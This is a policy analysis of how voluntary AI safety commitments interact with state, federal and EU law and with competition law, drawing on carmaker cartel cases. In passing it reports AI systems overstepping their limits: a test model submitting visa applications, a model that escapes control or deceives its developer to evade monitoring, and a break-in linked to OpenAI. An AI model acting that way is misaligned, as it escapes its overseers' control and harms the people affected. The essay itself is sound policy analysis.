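To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI safety level of z is worth 20z − z² to the public. If companies volunteer nothing, a campaign wins a law that requires level 5. For each unit they volunteer, the level a campaign would win rises by half a unit. Each unit of safety costs the companies 1 and fighting a campaign costs them 2, so they will volunteer any level below 7 (5 + 2) to avoid a campaign.

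| Cost of a campaign to the public | Voluntary level that prevents it | What happens | Public's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | Companies do nothing, and nobody campaigns | 0 |
| 48 | 2 | Companies volunteer 2 | 36 |
| 27 | 4 | Companies volunteer 4 | 64 |
| 12 | 6 | Companies volunteer 6 | 84 |
| 3 | 8 | Companies fight, and a law requires 5 | 72 |

As campaigning for a law gets cheaper, the threat of a law grows and companies do more voluntarily to prevent the campaign. Eventually, preventing it costs them more than losing to it, and the public ends up worse off than when campaigning was more expensive. Maxwell and colleagues therefore question whether governments should subsidise consumer groups' lobbying.

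In the middle rows, both the companies and the public gain from the voluntary rule. When a campaign costs 27, the companies pay 4 instead of 7. The public gets 64 instead of the 48 it would have had left after a campaign against companies that had volunteered nothing.

The public can lose if a promise weakens its case for a law. Suppose a campaign costs 30, and companies promise only level 2. Politicians who oppose regulation point to the promise, so a campaign would now win level 4 instead of 5. The public therefore doesn't campaign and gets 36. Without the promise, it would have campaigned and got 45.

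The model also assumes that companies can't take back what they volunteer, for example because they have built it into their equipment. But an AI company can withdraw a promise, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. If a company does this after the campaign for a law has collapsed, the public might end up with neither the law nor the promise.

To test the prediction about threats, Maxwell and colleagues looked at 17 toxic chemicals whose release American law didn't restrict. Total releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. The researchers used membership of conservation groups to gauge the threat of regulation in each state, and found lower releases where estimated membership was higher. They allowed for the possibility that pollution itself leads people to join these groups.

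States with many conservationists may also have customers and employees who dislike pollution, so the threat of law isn't the only possible explanation. But a new law would have applied to every chemical company, which fits what happened with Responsible Care, where the whole industry cut its emissions and members improved no faster than other companies.

### The Accord and the Senate bill

In September 2026, the threat of a federal AI law was unusually strong. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. The Express Tribune (2026) reports in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill* that the Senate blocked Republican John Kennedy's attempt to advance an AI "kill switch" bill without a normal vote.

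Mark Zuckerberg started thinking about what became the Accord about a week later, at a state dinner for China's president, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that Zuckerberg was sitting next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who has great influence over which bills reach a vote there. Administration officials and Nvidia's Jensen Huang then helped shape the text. A company that a law would regulate had therefore drafted the alternative, after Zuckerberg talked to someone who could help block the law.

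On 29 September, the day the executives signed, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that lets a single senator stop it. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes the bill, which would have:

- created an AI Safety Board with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls;
- given the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release;
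- required developers to report incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.

Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected to Warner's bill. He thought it gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted federal standards to address the "patchwork" of state laws as well. He was also working with senators from both parties on his own bill about catastrophic risks. His objections didn't depend on the Accord, so the Accord probably didn't defeat Warner's bill that day.

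The industry's "statement of principles" gave opponents of legislation something to cite. Johnson praised it outside the White House and didn't commit to any bill. When a reporter asked why tech leaders should be trusted to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people." His June order on AI had already rejected "overly burdensome regulation" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

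A president can veto a bill, so his opposition makes a campaign for a law more expensive. Companies then don't need to volunteer as much. This would help explain why the Accord asks for an auditor the company chooses, while Warner's bill called for a government board with binding standards.

The people behind the Accord disagree about what it is for. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated the work as finished and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Dario Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it only "a start". The text allows for later laws but includes no request for them.

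The early evidence favours Sacks's reading, because within hours the Speaker was using the Accord to answer calls for regulation. But the deadlines that the task force and the companies agreed in December made the promises more definite, and a bill requiring outside audits would be easier to pass if the largest developers were already paying for them. The signatories' support for such a bill would be strong evidence for Amodei's reading.

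OpenAI proposed a federal framework in June. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* treats the industry's voluntary commitments as building blocks for one. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company wants Congress to turn recent and pending state laws into national rules. A company that already follows such rules loses little when they become law, and its rivals then have to follow them too.

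### Safety frameworks that became law

California has already turned one voluntary practice into a legal duty. The California Legislature noted in *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) that the major developers had made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough. Since January 2026, the law has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. These are developers with revenue above $500 million whose models use more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training.

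New York's RAISE Act follows a similar design. In the EU, the AI Act imposes the legal duties, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 offers companies a way to show that they meet them. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the AI Act applies to both companies.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
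|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Main duties | Publish a framework and follow it; summarise risk assessments when releasing a frontier model | Much the same, with a new state office for oversight | Assess and reduce the most serious risks; signatories also send the EU a framework and a report on each model |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report without undue delay; the code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
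| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power over releases | Only through the company's own framework | Only through the company's own framework | Regulators can restrict or withdraw a model |

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, but it can affect products because companies must follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a company's framework requires a biological weapons filter before release, launching without one is a violation. A company that publishes a vaguer framework has less to comply with, and California sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable.

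Companies can also change their frameworks, but they must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. In February 2026, Anthropic could therefore remove its promise to pause without violating SB 53, as long as it explained the change.

California's fine is tiny for companies of this size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. By the rough estimate given earlier, postponing its next model by six weeks might cost it $3.8 billion, so the fine alone would hardly affect its decision whether to postpone. Embarrassment and the risk of a public court case probably matter more.

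The European fine is much larger. For a company with annual sales at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, 3% would be about $2 billion. Even that is less than the estimated cost of the delay, but a regulator that took the model off the European market could cost the company far more. The code also comes closer than the state laws to the Seoul promise not to release models with intolerable risks, because signatories must determine that the most serious risks are acceptable before they go ahead. They propose their own criteria, but European officials can challenge the result.

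SB 53's definition of a serious incident also leaves a gap. A model that escapes its developer's control counts if it causes death or injury. Otherwise, an incident counts only if it involves a catastrophe (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) or a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI might therefore have had no duty under SB 53 to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

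Both states had considered stricter rules. A California Legislature analysis describes SB 53 as "much narrower" than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in 2025 that would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed that ban.

This is roughly what Maxwell and colleagues' model predicts, since voluntary action reduces how much a law adds. Existing frameworks gave the governors a moderate standard that the largest companies could already meet. Heavy lobbying and fear of driving companies away could also explain the result.

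### Attempts to override state laws

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states while the country lacked a comprehensive federal framework, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The Trump administration wants fewer such laws, a policy that Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* traces to a December 2025 executive order on overriding state AI laws.

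A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, and Cruz was still calling for federal action on state laws at the end of September 2026. If Congress overrides state laws, SB 53 will no longer apply to whatever federal law pre-empts, because its text includes that exemption.

The effect on products would depend on what replaced the state laws. OpenAI's proposal would extend similar duties to the whole country. A federal law that cancelled the state rules without replacing them would remove both the duty to follow a published framework and the threat of stricter state laws. Maxwell and colleagues' evidence suggests that such threats can change what companies do, so voluntary commitments might weaken too.

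### What a broken promise can cost

A company can face legal trouble over a promise that no law required it to make. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, including misleading claims that matter to customers' decisions. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order and then seek penalties if the company violates it. In 2012, Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement.

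The FTC could easily pursue an AI company that advertised outside testing and never arranged any, but it would find it much harder to pursue one that sincerely promised to pause and later announced a change of mind. It would also have to be willing to bring a case. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the task force that agreed the Accord's deadlines with the companies, so he is well placed to notice a false claim of compliance, but he serves an administration that prefers self-policing.

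SB 53 makes such cases easier in California. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. A company has a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can seek the fines, so customers and rivals can't sue under this part of the law.

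Investors can sue when a company misleads them about something important and they lose money as a result. Regulators can also bring charges. In 2023 the mining company Vale agreed to pay $55.9 million to settle charges by the US securities regulator that it had misled investors about the safety of its dams, one of which had collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people. The regulator had accused Vale of manipulating safety audits, so the case is a useful warning for companies about to hire auditors under the Accord.

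Anthropic has been more exposed to such suits since its shares began trading in November. But it warned before the sale that safety measures might not keep up, which makes it harder for investors to argue that it misled them. Investor suits also compensate shareholders, who have nothing to claim if a broken promise harms the public but not the share price.

People outside the company can sue too, as the class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack shows. They generally can't enforce a public promise as a contract, but they can argue that the company was negligent. A court may then consider the company's safety policy as evidence of what a careful developer would have done. Evidence that executives dismissed employees' warnings about monitoring could be more damaging than any published promise.

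This kind of liability gives promises some force, but it also gives lawyers a reason to weaken them. If a company writes "we will test every model for two months" and then tests one for only a month, its promise becomes evidence against it. Vaguer wording, such as "we aim to test thoroughly", avoids this problem, and many frameworks already use it.

### The June review and the October directive

Trump's June order, which set up voluntary reviews of powerful models before release, binds federal agencies, not AI companies. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims authority to require a licence or advance approval for a model.

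Industry pressure probably shortened the government's review period for AI models. A draft order in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it, and some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order allows up to 30 days.

In early August, leading developers agreed to a confidential framework for these reviews. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials hadn't clearly defined either condition. The framework appears to exclude open-weight models. Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible,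 so the reviews seem more likely to affect when a model comes out than how a company trains it.

The review also seems to restrict what a company can do with its own model in the meantime. Submitted models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access. That could hinder a developer that uses its newest model for research. It would also reduce a risk that most commitments barely cover, since a model can do damage inside a company before any customer has it.

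Companies may find the review hard to refuse even though no law requires it. Smaller developers told Nolan they worried that customers would prefer "government-approved" models. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The government is also a large customer, and Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War shows that it can hurt a company without a new law.

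In October the administration's task force went further and told AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their products and correct it immediately. Visa applications submitted by a model that Anthropic was testing prompted the directive, according to Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate late reports, inadequate fixes or "a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

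Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is building a system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. A task force can't create a legal duty to report them just by announcing one, even if the announcement sounds like a legal order. That would take a law, or an agency with existing powers over the companies. Until some law backs the system, a company that reports late could lose contracts and goodwill but wouldn't be fined.

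The directive could still change how companies run their tests, because it covers the kind of incident that SB 53 may miss. The directive also calls for companies to fix the problem, whereas a disclosure law might only require them to describe it. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. It discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

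## When agreements between rivals hold safer technology back

Competition law limits what rivals may agree to do, even for good reasons, so it can make a safety agreement illegal. Authorities in the United States and Europe have used it against carmakers over agreements that the authorities said held back cleaner cars.

### The American smog case

By the late 1960s, the US government had encouraged carmakers to work together on devices that reduce exhaust fumes, according to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*. On 10 January 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, claiming that they had cooperated to delay the devices.

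Fifteen states made the same accusation the following year. According to the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970), the carmakers had agreed since at least 1953 not to compete on pollution controls. They allegedly agreed to assess outsiders' patents together, limit publicity about their research and fit new devices only on a date they all accepted. In 1961, for instance, they allegedly agreed to delay a device that controls fumes from the engine's crankcase until the 1963 models everywhere except California, although they could have fitted it nationwide to 1962 models and some companies were willing to do so.

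An agreement like this reverses the two-company game. Suppose two carmakers split a market worth 100, and a cleaner engine costs a company 10 but takes 15 in sales from a rival without one.

| | B fits the cleaner engine | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A fits the cleaner engine | 40, 40 | 55, 35 |
| A doesn't | 35, 55 | 50, 50 |

Each company does better by fitting the cleaner engine, whatever the other does, so competition leads both to fit it. The public gets cleaner air, and each company ends up with 40 instead of the 50 it would keep if they agreed to hold the engine back. Agreeing on a common installation date has a similar effect, because neither company can win customers by being first.

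Perhaps few car buyers in 1961 would have paid extra for a device to clean other people's air. The carmakers may have had more to fear from regulators, who could have required it everywhere once one company had shown that it worked.

The case ended on 29 October 1969 in a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California noted in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970) that a grand jury had investigated for 18 months without charging anyone, and that the companies refused to admit liability. The government had asked only for an order to stop the conduct, so the companies paid no fine.

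The original decree barred the carmakers from sharing confidential emissions technology and from presenting joint positions to regulators, according to ELR's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981). A later version, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), still banned agreements to delay pollution-control devices or to limit when each company could install them. It allowed lawful joint research and required the carmakers to license their older pollution-control patents for free.

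Because the government settled, the decree doesn't establish that the carmakers delayed anything. In a later private case, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the plaintiffs conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue.

### Clean exhaust in Europe

The European evidence is stronger because the companies admitted colluding. In July 2021 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, found that BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group had done so from June 2009 to October 2014.

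The companies' diesel cars removed harmful nitrogen oxides by injecting a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust. Cleaning the exhaust more thoroughly takes more AdBlue, so the car needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. According to the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), the companies coordinated the size of the tanks and the distance between refills, and shared their estimates of average AdBlue consumption.

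Suppose the companies agree on a 16-litre tank and 16,000 kilometres between refills. A car can then use an average of only 1 litre per 1,000 kilometres, which limits cleaning. Using 1.5 litres per 1,000 kilometres would require a 24-litre tank or a refill about every 10,700 kilometres, and either would break the agreement. Each company also knew that its rivals were unlikely to clean much beyond the legal minimum, so it risked losing few customers by stopping there too.

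The European Commission fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW €373 million for taking part in a cartel that restricted technical development, according to EACCNY's *EU Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition*. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. The fines include a 20% reduction because the Commission had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development.

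BMW insisted that the talks had no influence on its products. Its spokesman, Rebstock, says in *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* that the company built tanks much larger than those discussed and fitted two in most of its vehicles. That was no defence, because an agreement of this kind is illegal even if nobody carries it out, as Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory?* explains. What the companies built does matter for judging the damage, but the Commission didn't determine whether their cars cleaned their exhaust better than the law required, so nobody knows how much pollution the agreement caused.

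### What competition law allows

American law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as those to fix prices, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against benefits such as a better or cheaper product. Safety alone doesn't justify suppressing competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, although the association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work.

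EU law expressly forbids agreements that limit technical development. It can make an exception for an agreement that brings real improvements, gives customers a fair share of them, imposes only necessary restrictions and leaves enough competition in the market.

The Commission's letter to the carmakers is unusually helpful because it also lists cooperation that its competition staff saw no reason to pursue.

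| What the carmakers did together | Why the staff accepted it |
|---|---|
| Standardised the opening of the AdBlue tank | Drivers could use any bottle or pump, and the cars cleaned no worse |
| Set minimum quality requirements for parts | Each company could demand more |
| Developed software for dosing AdBlue | Each company configured it for its own cars |
| Discussed how many places to refill drivers would need | They could share data on demand only as anonymous totals |
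| Prepared a common position on future laws | They could use it to influence legislation, but not to coordinate their products |

In most of these cases, each company could still make a cleaner car than its rivals. The Commission's 2023 guidelines apply the same principle to sustainability standards by requiring that companies remain free to exceed them.

Companies that agree not to advertise an improvement have less reason to make it, and the agreement can also break the law. In April 2025 the EU fined carmakers and their trade association €458 million in a case that included an agreement to stay silent about recycled materials in new cars, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels fines manufacturers EUR 458m over car recycling cartel*.

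### Three agreements between AI companies

Sharing test results about a danger is probably legal. If two companies warn each other about a jailbreak that works on both their models, each can fix the flaw without limiting what it sells. The legal risk grows if they also exchange prices, launch dates or details of unreleased models. BMW said its settlement acknowledged "excessive transparency" between the carmakers.

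This is a problem for voluntary commitments because companies sometimes need such information to know whether rivals are keeping a promise or, in Anthropic's case, whether a competitor clause applies. The legal risk would be lower if outside evaluators told each company only whether the others had met a condition.

A common minimum safeguard is also likely to be legal if companies can exceed it. The carmakers' pledge on emergency braking set this kind of minimum. AI companies could agree that every model with dangerous biological knowledge must have a filter that passes a certain test. They would take a much greater legal risk by agreeing not to build better filters, or by writing the test so that only their own products could pass.

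**Jointly delaying a model** is the hardest kind of agreement to defend. If three companies agree not to release anything above a certain capability before March, they limit what customers can buy and how quickly products improve. They could argue that they need the time for safety, but the engineers' association made a similar argument and lost. A short delay while the companies jointly repaired a shared flaw would be easier to defend, because courts can accept a restriction that a useful joint project needs. A company that delays its own model without consulting its rivals, as Anthropic says it is doing, avoids the problem.

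Government support doesn't necessarily protect an agreement from a lawsuit, since the US government encouraged the carmakers to cooperate before it sued them. The signatories of the White House Accord should therefore be careful about adding a joint delay to it, even if the administration's task force supports the idea.

A lawsuit already claims that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The report appeared nine days after Amodei's call for a slowdown. Rival executives' public replies to him set no dates or limits, so they are weak evidence of an agreement. But OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Deccan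 Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The plaintiffs will presumably want to know what those companies discussed.

### The dispute over an exemption

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration used the term to mean an attempt to keep competitors out. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. But the two requests can be consistent, since a company might want to agree on a limit with rivals now and have a law replace it later.

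In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, backed a much narrower bill to protect AI companies that share information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Earlier that year, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Protection for sharing threat information would help companies warn each other about jailbreaks, but it wouldn't cover a joint delay.

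Many lawyers think AI companies need less antitrust relief than they asked for. Evan Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For example, companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan.

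For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of unnamed competition experts about a joint slowdown. Almost none wanted Congress to write a special exemption, but several wanted guidance from the authorities. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that if authorities accepted safety as an excuse for suppressing competition, other social goals would become excuses too. A third thought the government should regulate frontier models directly, because developers had shown they lacked the incentive to keep them safe.

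Antitrust guidance would probably be enough to let companies share test results or set a minimum safeguard. It would protect them less if they agreed to a delay, because a letter from the Justice Department doesn't stop customers from suing for three times their losses. Companies that want a firm legal basis for slowing down together therefore need Congress to permit it or, better, to set the limit itself.

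### Whether safety rules protect large companies

Critics on the left and right suspect that the largest companies want safety rules that would keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Bolt (2026) warns in *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly* that regulation could cement the dominance of big technology companies.

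Safety rules can cost small developers a larger share of their sales than large ones. A $10 million outside audit would take about 0.015% of Anthropic's annual sales at its third-quarter rate, but 20% of the sales of a start-up that sells $50 million a year. A rule can avoid much of this burden by exempting small developers from its main duties, as California's SB 53 does.

The charge fits a voluntary slowdown less well. If only the leaders slow down, everyone else gets time to catch up, including the open-weight developers already close behind. The leaders would gain more if a law or their suppliers forced challengers to slow down too. Two of those suppliers, Google and Nvidia, signed the Accord. An exemption that let such companies jointly refuse to supply developers outside an agreement would give them a powerful way to hurt smaller rivals, so Congress would have good reason to leave joint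 refusals out of any exemption.

### Minimums, maximums and timetables

Suppose one company would choose to test each new model for six weeks, while its rival would choose two. The effect of an agreement between them depends on whether it sets a minimum or a maximum testing time.

| Agreement | Careful company tests for | Hasty company tests for |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 weeks | 2 weeks |
| At least 4 weeks | 6 weeks | 4 weeks |
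| Exactly 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| At most 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |

Only the four-week minimum adds testing at one company without removing any at the other. But the careful company may still decide that four weeks is now acceptable and cut its own testing, much as British drinks companies cut sugar to just below the tax threshold and then stopped. Publishing each company's results would give the careful company a reason to keep doing more than the minimum.

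A shared timetable is harder to judge for AI than it was for exhaust devices, because a new model can bring both new dangers and better safeguards. If nobody may release a model before March, a company that finishes better safeguards in January gains nothing by finishing early, and its customers keep using an older model that may behave worse. The companies could instead agree that each will wait until an independent evaluator confirms that its safeguards work. The company with the better safeguards could then launch in January, and its rivals would lose customers until they caught up.
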